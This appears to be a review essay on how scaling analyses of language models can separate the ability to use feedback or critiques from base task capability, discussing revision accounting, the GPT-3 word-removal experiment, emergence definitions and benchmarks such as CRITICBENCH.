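# Separating the ability to use feedback from base capability in scaling analyses of language models

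## What is being separated, and why accuracy after feedback does not show it

A large language model is a program that generates text, and researchers usually measure its size by its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. People often use these models in rounds. The model writes an answer, a person or another program points out a fault, and the model writes a new version. Larger models tend to improve more from this than smaller ones, and researchers disagree about why. Larger models may have an ability to use feedback that smaller ones lack, they may be better at the task with or without feedback, or the scoring may hide the progress that smaller models make. To choose between these explanations, one has to separate the ability to use feedback from base capability, which is how well a model does the task without feedback.

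### The basic experiment

A revising model answers a problem, receives feedback and writes a new version, and a checker scores both versions. Feedback can be any message about the answer, from "wrong" to a written explanation; feedback that names a flaw in words is a critique. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) used this setup. A "student" model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a "teacher" model commented on every failed attempt. The problems included olympiad mathematics, competitive programming, linguistic puzzles and grid puzzles.

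A scaling analysis runs the same test on models of different sizes and compares the results. The thirteen models in that study ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters.

A model's first-attempt accuracy is the share of problems it solves before any feedback, and it is the usual measure of base capability. The raw gain is accuracy after feedback minus first-attempt accuracy. Neither accuracy after feedback nor raw gain measures how well a model uses feedback, though both appear to.

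### An accounting identity

A revision can turn out in four ways: a right answer stays right or becomes wrong, and a wrong answer becomes right or stays wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, showed that two rates capture all four. Let A be first-attempt accuracy, b the share of right answers that the revision spoils, and s the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after revision, A′, is then

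A′ = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)s

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the repaired ones. The formula is bookkeeping and holds for any model and any kind of feedback. Subtracting A from both sides gives the raw gain:

A′ − A = (1 − A)s − Ab

The factor 1 − A, the share of problems still unsolved before feedback, is the headroom.

Suppose two models each correct half their errors after feedback (s = 0.5) and never change a right answer to a wrong one (b = 0). The first starts at 20% accuracy. Out of 100 problems, it gets 80 wrong, corrects 40 and ends at 60%, a gain of 40 points. The second starts at 80%, gets 20 wrong, corrects 10 and ends at 90%, a gain of 10 points. Raw gain makes the weaker model look four times as good at using feedback, while final accuracy favors the stronger one, even though both corrected the same share of their errors. Dividing the gain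 by the headroom (normalized gain) gives 0.5 for both, although this adjustment has its own problems.

Setting b to zero is realistic for many experiments. Cupiał and colleagues and *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) both end the exchange as soon as the checker accepts an answer, so a right answer never goes back for revision. But b can be large in other experiments. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI research agents rewrote whole reports in response to guidance, and the new versions failed up to 24% of the criteria that the earlier ones had met.

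A small b can outweigh a much larger s when a model's initial accuracy is high. Yang and colleagues asked models each question again without giving them feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 8.3% for the Llama model. But because most of its first answers were right, those changes lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points, while correcting 23.9% of its errors raised it by only 1.5.

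Over several rounds, the effect of the starting accuracy A can disappear. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that b and s stay constant from round to round and derives that accuracy then approaches s/(s + b), whatever A was. With b = 0 and any positive s, that limit is 100%.

A remaining difficulty is that each model's s is measured on its own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their mistakes at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's remaining errors were "deeper". In the worked example, the 20 problems the stronger model got wrong are probably harder than most of the 80 the weaker model got wrong. If so, the two models differ in skill even when their values of s are equal.

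### Four routes to a repaired answer

A higher s can mean that the model understood the feedback better, was better able to carry out the fix, solved the problem on a second try regardless of the feedback, or received better feedback. Only the first of these clearly reflects the ability to use feedback.

**Understanding the feedback.** *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline questions on other subjects. GPT-5.2 answered an off-topic question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and received feedback that it should have declined. In each later attempt, it kept arguing the point and merely recommended a different painting job. Declining is easy, so a lack of ability at the task can hardly explain this. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt. Such failures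 are common. Of 842 revisions that the researchers had another model classify, 22% met none of the outstanding requests and 44% met all of them.

Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether failing to carry out a fix counts as failing to use feedback. For example, a model told that a sum should run over odd numbers only might restate the point correctly but then add the numbers wrong. Cupiał and colleagues would count this against its use of feedback, since they describe improving from feedback as recognizing what is actionable, preserving what is correct and revising what caused the failure. This view is sensible because a user who still has a wrong answer has gained nothing from the feedback.

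The objection is that the model would have made the same addition error if the original question had asked for odd numbers. Its weakness is in arithmetic, which is base capability. If execution counts as feedback use, every improvement at the task raises "feedback use" by definition, and there is no point in asking whether feedback use is separate from base capability. But leaving execution out entirely goes too far, because part of it has no counterpart in a first attempt. A reviser must change one thing without breaking the rest, and Yen and colleagues found that many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement the earlier version had met. A study that claims to have found a separate ability therefore has to state how much of execution it includes.

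A model can correct a failed answer without using feedback, because models usually generate text with some randomness and a new attempt may succeed by chance. A model that solves a given problem three times in ten will, on average, also solve it in three of ten fresh attempts after a failure. Yen and colleagues measured this on tasks that require specialist knowledge, where a rubric lists the requirements an answer must meet. New attempts made without feedback or access to the earlier answer fixed 36.5% of the requirements that the first attempt had failed, compared with 34.4% when the model was told only that it had failed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code-writing models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better by starting afresh than by revising a failed program. The usual way to account for this is a retry control, a condition with the same number of attempts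 but no informative feedback.

**Better feedback.** In the same specialist tasks, five models revising their work fixed 36.8% of the failed requirements when the critiques came from a model that had not seen the rubric, no better than with fresh attempts. The same five fixed 73.8% when the critiques came from a model that had seen it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, also held the first answers constant. One model answered 100 olympiad problems and got 48 wrong. Different reviewers then accepted or rejected those answers, and the model revised the rejected ones. It repaired none of the 48 with a weak reviewer, 9 when it reviewed its own answers, and 12 with a mid-sized reviewer from another model family. So s went from 0 to 0.25 while the revising model stayed the same. The pilot is too small to separate 9 from 12, and some of the variation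 reflects which errors each reviewer caught rather than how well it explained them.

This last route can mislead a scaling analysis in which each model criticizes its own work, because a larger model may both write better critiques and use them better. Cupiał and colleagues avoided the problem by pairing every model as student with every model as teacher.

*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) found that models with higher accuracy before feedback gained more from it, and took this to mean that better models have "greater improving capability". The correlation does need an explanation, because if all the models corrected the same share of their errors and kept all their correct answers, the better ones would gain fewer points. But any of the four routes could explain it, so the correlation alone does not establish the paper's interpretation.

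### Sharpness and separateness

Two questions about feedback and model size are easy to confuse. The first is whether there is a threshold size below which the measured ability is near zero and above which it rises quickly. The second is whether the ability that changes is separate from base capability, so that two models equally good at the task could still differ in how well they use the same feedback.

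The word "emergent" adds to the confusion. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that academic work most often calls an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. That definition concerns when an ability appears and leaves open whether it is new. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes an argument that so-called emergent abilities come from predictable growth in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If that argument is right, a model's score can jump without the model having gained a new ability.

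The four invented cases below show why answering either question does not answer the other. In each case, four models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters receive the same feedback. The cases exclude repairs that a retry control would also have produced.

| Invented case | First-attempt accuracy, smallest to largest model | Share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp and separate | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 0%, 0%, 45%, 50% |
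| Sharp, not separate | 0%, 0%, 45%, 50% | 0%, 0%, 45%, 50% |
| Gradual and separate | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |
| Gradual, not separate | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |

In the sharp and separate case, the models draft business letters equally well, but only the two larger ones can work out which sentence a comment refers to. In the sharp but not separate case, the task is long multiplication. The two smaller models cannot multiply, so they fail on the first attempt and again after a critique points out the faulty line. The share of errors repaired at each model size is the same in both cases, so plotting it against size would show the same threshold.

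In an example of the gradual and separate case, all four models translate equally well, but each larger one follows a few more of an editor's remarks. School algebra can illustrate the last case, with larger models making fewer mistakes per line whether writing a solution or correcting one. Here too the repair rates match exactly.

Only the column for first-attempt accuracy distinguishes the members of each pair. With real models, even that column would not be enough to separate the two abilities, because both can improve with model size. The invented cases avoid this problem by assumption, but a real study needs models that match in first-attempt accuracy and differ in something else.

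### Why the distinction matters

Several training methods depend on a model's ability to revise. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a person criticizes a model's output, a model writes several revisions, and the original model trains on the best one. If the revisions ignore the criticism, the original model has nothing useful to learn from them. The researchers used only 175-billion-parameter models for the main work because smaller ones had almost never passed a simple word-removal test.

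Newer methods work with much smaller models but have a similar dependence on model size. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) let a model reread its own attempt alongside the feedback, then train it to match the resulting judgments when it cannot see the feedback. On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with this method, against 41.2% with a standard method that learns only from pass or fail. The advantage shrank in smaller models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older family did worse with the new method than with the standard one. They suggest that accurate hindsight is "emergent with scale".

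He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, found that a measurement made before training predicts how much the training improves a model. The measurement is the model's accuracy with extra information in its prompt minus its accuracy without it. Across four sizes of one model family, this gap predicted the improvement almost linearly (R² = 0.977). However, the extra information included a solution from another attempt as well as feedback, so the gap does not isolate the model's ability to use feedback.

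If a small model fails at this kind of training because it lacks a distinct skill, one remedy is to train that skill. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, did so with practice dialogues between a student model and a teacher that could see the solution. Ordinary training on single answers raised first-attempt accuracy just as much, but only the dialogue-trained model's lead grew over further rounds of feedback.

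If the small model is merely too weak at the task, training it to read critiques will do little, and it makes more sense to use a stronger model. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) shows a pattern that would support this choice. Its method, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes after seeing demonstrations, trailed ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters but led by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. If the failure instead comes from a score that gives no credit for a nearly correct revision, the score is the first thing to replace, and the model may need no change.

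## The view that using feedback is a distinct skill that appears with size

On this view, a small model fails to revise its work because it cannot use comments on a text to change it, not because it lacks knowledge of the task. Models gain this skill only once they are large enough. The main early evidence dates from 2022 and 2023 and concerns GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Those models are long obsolete, so the sizes below are of historical interest, but researchers still argue in the same way.

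### The word-removal experiment

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) proposed training models on revisions written in response to human criticism. They first needed to know which models could revise at all, so they built a test with criticism that was very easy to act on.

A program drew one to ten insults from a list of 25 and put them into a sentence with the words "nice person", making 50 sentences for each number of insults. The model then had to rewrite a sentence without one, two or three named insults. One sentence was "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot." The researchers told the model that the ideal text "should remove the word jerk, but otherwise be unchanged", and supplied "You are" as the start of the new version. The correct continuation was "such a nice person and an idiot."

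The researchers scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole output equals the target. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so each model had one answer per item and could not succeed through random variation. If they paired every sentence with every possible number of removals, the test had 1,350 items, which fits the reported standard errors of 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points.

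| Models | Ada (about 350 million parameters) | Babbage (about 1.3 billion) | Curie (about 6.7 billion) | Davinci (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

The InstructGPT models are versions of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the models it offered, so the researchers relied on estimates from EleutherAI, an open research group. EleutherAI had compared the models' benchmark scores with published scores for GPT-3 versions of known size. The scores matched closely, which EleutherAI described as suggestive but not "ironclad".

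Scheurer and colleagues reported the test again in their 2023 follow-up, with figures that differed from the originals by at most 0.6 points. Both times they concluded that only the 175-billion-parameter models used feedback often enough to matter.

### Why the result looks like a skill of its own

The critique in this test contains the whole fix, so a model needs no outside knowledge to delete "jerk", whereas it would need mathematics to correct an olympiad proof even after someone had pointed out the error. A model that fails this test therefore seems to have failed to act on the critique.

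The design also avoids several problems that affect other feedback experiments. Every model revised the same sentences with the same feedback, so none had harder errors to correct, and greedy decoding ruled out lucky second tries. The models could therefore differ only in how well they understood the feedback and carried out the fix, which here is just a deletion.

The InstructGPT scores give this view some support. If the small models had failed only because they were not used to following instructions, instruction training should have helped them. It made almost no difference to the two smallest, and Curie did worse with it. However, the prompt was a text to be continued, a format that suits the original GPT-3 models, so the comparison may understate how much instruction training can help.

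Scheurer and colleagues also tested a more realistic task. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT summarized 100 Reddit posts, the researchers wrote feedback on the summaries, and the model revised them. With feedback, 72% of the revisions incorporated at least one of its points, compared with 15% without it. In one case, a woman suspected that her boyfriend had lied about visiting an old flame. The researchers asked the model to drop the word "committed" and to mention that he had already denied the visit. The model made both changes with this feedback and neither without it.

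The gap between 72% and 15% exaggerates the effect, though. For the 72% figure, the model wrote 20 revisions and a program selected the one most similar to the feedback. The revisions without feedback were not selected this way and were often exact copies of the first draft.

The 2023 follow-up made a fairer comparison on a larger set of posts, with hired workers judging whether a revision fixed the most important fault. A single revision did so 49.6% of the time with feedback and 30.8% without it. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the rate with feedback to 57.4%. Human judges preferred the revision to the first draft 63.9% of the time with feedback and 59.4% without. Asking for a better summary, without giving feedback, therefore accounted for about two thirds of the margin over 50%.

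Feedback clearly affected what the large model wrote. But neither study gave the summaries to smaller models, so the evidence about size comes from word removal alone.

### How the result fits the definition of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, a definition many later papers use. On a graph of performance against size, the score stays near chance up to some point and then climbs well above it, so nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the trend from small models. Word removal appears to fit this pattern, since the scores of Ada and Babbage, 1.0% and 1.1%, gave little reason to expect 38.5% for Davinci.

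Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it brings no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough. One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. In another case, which is closer to feedback, adding explanations to the example answers in a prompt helped only a model with 280 billion parameters. Someone who holds the distinct-skill view can see using these explanations as similar to using feedback, since both require the model to apply a comment on one answer when writing another.

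The results fit this view less well under the second definition. Without the feedback, a model could not know which insult to delete and would score close to zero. Curie's score of 8.7% therefore shows a small benefit from feedback, and it is eight times Babbage's score. The benefit starts at 6.7 billion parameters or below, and the 175-billion-parameter model uses feedback more reliably, though it still failed more than 60% of the time.

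The definition also doesn't imply that an ability always appears at the same size. Wei and colleagues describe an instruction-training method that at first helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Other researchers soon got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not. The sizes in the word-removal table may likewise reflect how OpenAI trained one family of models.

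### What the experiment did not control for

To pass the test, a model had to delete the right words and reproduce everything else, which could include nine other insults. The researchers did not measure how well each model could copy such a sentence unchanged. If Babbage skips or repeats a word when copying a list of ten insults, it will fail no matter how well it understood the feedback.

The targets may have made this worse. In the printed example, the correct answer lacks the comma after "nice person", although the prompt asks for no other changes, so a model that kept the comma would have scored zero on that item. Exact match may also exaggerate the jump between model sizes, because an answer with one wrong word scores zero, the same as a completely wrong sentence.

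The closest evidence on copying and editing without feedback comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Wei and colleagues sorted its tests by how scores changed with model size. They classed "repeat copy logic" as emergent and found that no model did better than chance on "simple text editing". These tests differ from word removal, so they cannot replace the missing control, but they show that small models can fail at manipulating text when no feedback is involved.

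Scheurer and colleagues also did not test the models on the same edits phrased as ordinary instructions, such as "Rewrite this sentence without the word jerk." The feedback they used is already close to that instruction. If a model did equally well with both wordings, the test would be measuring how well it follows editing instructions.

Using feedback can reasonably be defined as following instructions about an existing text. But anyone who defines it this way can no longer claim that the skill is separate from base capability, because editing on request is then the task itself. Starting all the models from the same faulty sentence did not make them equally capable. The larger ones were probably better at copying, editing and following instructions.

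A better test would ask models of each size to copy a sentence, edit it under a plain instruction, and edit it in response to criticism. If small models could do the first two but not the third, that would be strong evidence that using feedback is a distinct skill. Existing results do not show whether small models follow this pattern.

The evidence for a sharp threshold is also weak, because Davinci is 26 times the size of Curie and the study tested nothing in between, although OpenAI had trained a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 that appears in Wei and colleagues' list of models. The GPT-3 scores rise by about 3 points per doubling of size between Babbage and Curie, and by about 6 between Curie and Davinci. Either a steady climb or a sudden jump at 100 billion parameters would produce those figures. The rate of improvement changes more for InstructGPT, from about 1 point per doubling to about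 6, but its scores have the same gap between model sizes.

### A separate skill without a fixed threshold

More recent work still treats using feedback as a separate skill but drops the claim that it appears at a fixed size. Klissarov and colleagues describe it "not as an emergent property, but as a distinct, trainable skill". They find that it increases with size among Google's Gemini 2.5 models, but that training can make up for much of a difference in size. After training in feedback dialogues about mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of hard applied mathematics problems.

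The results from Hübotter and colleagues also count against a fixed threshold. Their training method did worse than standard training on an older model with 1.5 billion parameters but helped slightly on a newer one with 0.6 billion, so the size at which it starts to help depends on the model family. They attribute the trend to in-context learning in general and do not claim a skill specific to feedback.

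Klissarov and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that using feedback is separate from base capability. The first is a comparison between models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same first-attempt accuracy on HardMath2, but GPT-5 solved more problems after feedback. The word-removal study lacked such a comparison, although this one covers only one pair of models on one set of problems. The two models may also have received feedback of different quality, since both Gemini and GPT models seem to have served as teachers.

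The second is transfer between subjects. If practice with feedback in mathematics improves the use of feedback elsewhere, the model has probably learned more than mathematics. The researchers compared the original Gemini 2.5 Flash with two versions trained on mathematics, one on single answers and one on feedback dialogues. They tested each model on three other kinds of problem, with a teacher model giving feedback.

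| Accuracy with feedback | Original model | Trained on single answers | Trained on feedback dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguistic puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

Only the dialogue training carried over, which is hard to explain if it improved only mathematical ability. But two thirds of the total gain comes from the linguistic puzzles, and the scores combine first and later attempts, so better first attempts could account for some of the gain. An experiment with a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, gives more direct evidence. After dialogue training in mathematics, its advantage on programming problems appeared in the later rounds, once it had received feedback.

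The trained Gemini model also improved at some tasks that involved no teacher, such as finding a way through mazes, where its score rose from 75.0% to 87.5%. Klissarov and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill is fundamental. It could equally mean that the training improved something broader, such as the tendency to abandon a failed approach. In one of their examples, the untrained model received precise corrections to a differential equation problem and gave the same wrong answer three times. A model that stopped repeating failed answers would do better with or without feedback.

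In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) found that dialogue training in mathematics improved the use of feedback in programming, and that dialogue training in programming improved it in mathematics. They also cite earlier work suggesting that common training methods may reduce a model's ability to use feedback. If so, a model could get better at solving problems alone while getting worse at revising. Cupiał and colleagues call first-attempt accuracy and the use of feedback "different capabilities".

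## The view that larger models are simply better at the task

A simpler explanation for why larger models revise better is that they are better at the task itself. To revise a proof, a model has to know the relevant theorems, follow the reasoning and write correct steps, just as it does when writing the proof in the first place. Larger models usually know more and reason better, so they should revise better than smaller ones even if every model understands feedback equally well.

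A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model repairs an answer only if it understands the feedback and then carries out the fix correctly. Two models each understand 90% of the feedback, but the smaller one carries out 20% of the fixes correctly and the larger one 80%. The smaller model then repairs 18% of its errors and the larger one 72%. An experiment that counted only repairs would make the larger model look four times as good at using feedback, although both models understand it equally well.

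### How task ability improves revisions

A capable model can recover from a failure by making a fresh attempt at the problem. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini each solved at most 18% of a set of planning puzzles. Both reached 18% when the researchers only prompted them again and let them keep their progress, and more informative feedback did not improve the result. Llama 3.1 8B solved no puzzles even with feedback. The content of the feedback may have mattered more for GPT-5-Thinking, which solved 68%, the best result of any model, when the feedback included suggestions.

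Task knowledge also helps when feedback identifies a needed correction but leaves out some of the details. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary that places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary adds "in the video game Minecraft". The critique never mentioned Minecraft, so the reviser had to find the name in the story, which calls its king "Minecraft Steve", and know that Minecraft is a game.

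*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave models this kind of feedback on 1,000 problems in fields such as law and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and after each attempt the feedback identified the requirements the model had missed. Over five attempts, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 1.4% to 30.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.7% to 69.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Neither improved when asked to revise without feedback, so new attempts alone do not explain the gains. The larger model may have had more of the missing knowledge. But the 405-billion-parameter version reached only 64.9%, although it started slightly ahead of the 70-billion-parameter version.

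A third possibility is that larger models start from better drafts, which need fewer corrections. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by giving different models identical drafts. The models had to reach an exact word count while keeping certain words, and after each of up to eight revisions a program reported exactly what was still wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than those of three other models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. It also did better with their drafts than with its own.

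Differences in drafts therefore cannot explain Llama's lead, and neither can size. A defender of the base-capability view could reply that Llama is simply better at controlling text length, which is the task here. Size did matter within the Qwen3 family. In the main test, where each model revised its own drafts, success on these length tasks rose from 1.5% for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to 30.0% for the one with 32 billion.

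### Revision with and without critiques

If larger models revise better because they are better at the task, they should also revise better without feedback. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with five models that summarized one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained all five on human examples of writing, criticizing and revising summaries. The training set included 14,323 revised summaries, and the researchers left out the critique for half of these. The models learned both to revise in response to a critique ("conditional refinement") and to revise without one ("direct refinement").

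In the test, each model criticized and revised its own summary. It could write several critiques and use the one it rated most helpful. If it rated the revision worse than the original, it kept the original. The researchers measured how often the final summary was better than the original.

Both kinds of revision clearly improved the larger models' summaries but had little or no effect on the smaller models', even though the larger models' summaries had fewer flaws to correct. Human judges found nothing to criticize in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'.

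The similarity between the two conditions is strong evidence for the base-capability view. The small models failed to improve their summaries with or without critiques. If the researchers had tested only revision with critiques, the failure would have looked like an inability to use feedback.

Critiques helped the larger models only to a limited extent. Revision with a critique beat direct refinement only when the model chose the best of several critiques, which takes extra computation. With roughly the same computation, a model could write eight new summaries and keep the best, which worked about as well. Writing eight direct refinements and keeping the best seemed to work better, although the results were noisy.

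However, the experiment compares two kinds of revision, while the base-capability view is about both revising and answering. A small model could write decent first drafts but lack a general ability to improve existing text, with or without critiques. The small models may also have received worse critiques, since every model wrote its own. When the researchers made the models revise every summary, the small ones did exceptionally badly with critiques. Either poor critiques or an inability to use good ones could explain this.

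As a measure of size, the researchers ranked the five models by how well they predicted human-written examples after training, not by number of parameters, because the models had learned from different data. Those examples included critiques and revisions as well as summaries, so the ranking probably reflects some skill at revising.

### Critiques that help smaller models more

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found a different pattern in *Constitutional AI*, which develops a way to make an AI assistant less harmful by having it correct its own replies. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, criticizes its answer according to a written principle, and revises it. The researchers also tried asking for a revision directly, without the critique. They compared the results using a 52-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two replies people would judge less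 harmful.

Critiques improved the scores of the smaller models but made no noticeable difference for the larger ones. This fits the base-capability view if a large model can already identify what is harmful in its reply and so gains little from writing a critique. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first replies, so the improvement probably came mostly from abilities the model already had. However, Bai and colleagues warn that the scoring becomes less reliable at high scores, so it may have hidden some benefit for large models.

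The smaller models gained the most, which is also evidence against a minimum model size for critiques to help. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) similarly suggests that a self-critique step is especially useful for weaker models in mathematics.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found the same pattern with feedback from outside the model. The table shows how often a small and a large model fixed a faulty answer. The last column gives the gain from feedback as a share of the faults the model failed to fix without it.

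| Type of data and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gain as a share of remaining faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial faults, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Artificial faults, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Naturalistic data, small model | 26% | 53% | 36% |
| Naturalistic data, large model | 70% | 89% | 63% |

The small model gained more points on both datasets, but mainly because it could fix so few faults without feedback. Relative to the faults each model left unfixed without feedback, the large model gained slightly more on the artificial data and much more on the naturalistic data. The base-capability view can explain this too, because a model may need subject knowledge to make the fix after feedback identifies the fault.

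### Answering, judging and correcting

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) measures several abilities of the same models separately. It contains about 3,800 answers by eight models to questions in areas such as mathematics, common sense and programming, and 48.4% of these answers are correct. Each tested model answered the questions itself, judged whether the existing answers were correct, and tried to correct them after writing its own critique.

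In a further condition, an oracle (a source with access to which answers are correct) limited corrections to wrong answers without revealing the right ones. Every correct answer stayed unchanged, so the share of wrong answers that each model repaired can be calculated from its final score. The table shows six of the fifteen models that did all these tasks. The judging score combines how many wrong answers a model caught with how often it was right when it called an answer wrong.

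| Model | Answering directly | Judging | Correcting | Correcting with oracle | Wrong answers repaired with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 31.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 51.0 | 5% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 39.4 | 32.5 | 45.8 | 50.9 | 5% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 55.5 | 52.5 | 46.9 | 55.4 | 14% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 58.4 | 64.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 61.2 | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 51% |

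Models that answered better also tended to judge and correct better. Across all fifteen models, Lin and colleagues' scores for answering correlate more strongly with those for correcting (0.87) than with those for judging (0.80), although they describe the link with correcting as the weaker one. Correcting did improve more slowly, since a model that answered 10 points better typically judged about 9 points better but corrected only about 5 points better. Without the oracle, only four models raised the share of correct answers above the original 48.4%.

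These correlations fit the base-capability view, but the oracle results are harder to reconcile with it. A model that ignored each wrong answer it received and solved the problem from scratch would do as well on those problems as it normally does. It would also get credit for the answers that were already correct, including some it could not have produced itself, so its final score should be at least as high as its score for answering directly.

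Yet four of the six strongest models scored lower when correcting with the oracle's help than when answering directly. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 61.2% with the oracle and 62.7% without it. Lin and colleagues describe this as a general pattern among the stronger models, although GPT-4 and the chat version of LLaMA-2 70B scored 0.5 and 4.1 points higher with the oracle.

Even GPT-4 may have done worse when shown wrong answers than it would have by answering directly. If it directly solves 95% of the problems whose ready-made answers were correct, it must also solve about 55% of the rest to reach its overall score of 74.3%. When shown the wrong answers to those remaining problems, it repaired only 51%.

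So these models probably failed to correct answers to some problems that they could solve on their own, which would not happen if revising depended only on task ability. The prompt may explain part of the shortfall, since GPT-3.5's correction score without the oracle was 51.2% when the prompt contained worked examples and 44.7% when it did not. Lin and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers influenced the models.

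### The influence of a wrong draft

More recent experiments support that explanation. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models solved problems from scratch and after seeing a wrong solution. One task was the Game of 24, where the goal is to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The researchers told the models to check the earlier solution before writing their own.

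| Model | Solved from scratch | Solved after seeing one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| Nemotron-7B | 75.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 32.9% |

The new solutions were structured like the wrong ones. Accuracy generally still dropped when the models were told in the prompt that the earlier solution was wrong, so a failure to notice the error cannot fully explain the drop. The strongest models were much less affected. On a set of hard competition problems from 2024, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.8%.

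All six models in the table solved about the same share of puzzles from scratch, but their accuracy differed widely after they saw a wrong solution. In each of the three families, the larger model lost less accuracy. Model size therefore seems to affect something besides accuracy from scratch, such as the ability to set aside a bad draft. Training can improve this ability. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. When the model was shown a wrong solution, its accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 17.5% before the training to 40.6% after it. The model still did better without a draft, at 51.9%, and the training made it worse at using correct drafts.

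One could defend the base-capability view by counting resistance to bad drafts as part of general reasoning ability. But if base capability includes everything that helps a model revise, no experiment could show that using feedback is separate from it.

### What the view predicts

The strict form of this view predicts that models with equal base capability will benefit equally from the same feedback on the same drafts, whatever their size. Lee and colleagues found that models whose first answers met every requirement about 8% of the time finished anywhere from 70.5% to 93.3%, though their first drafts may have differed in how many requirements they missed. The view also predicts that if much of the gain comes from solving problems afresh, much of it should remain when the feedback contains no useful information. Researchers have tested this in code repair.

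Most of the evidence for this view is weaker than a test of these predictions, because it consists of correlations across models of different sizes. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but growing taller does not teach a child words. Similarly, larger models could be better both at a task and at using feedback without one ability causing the other.

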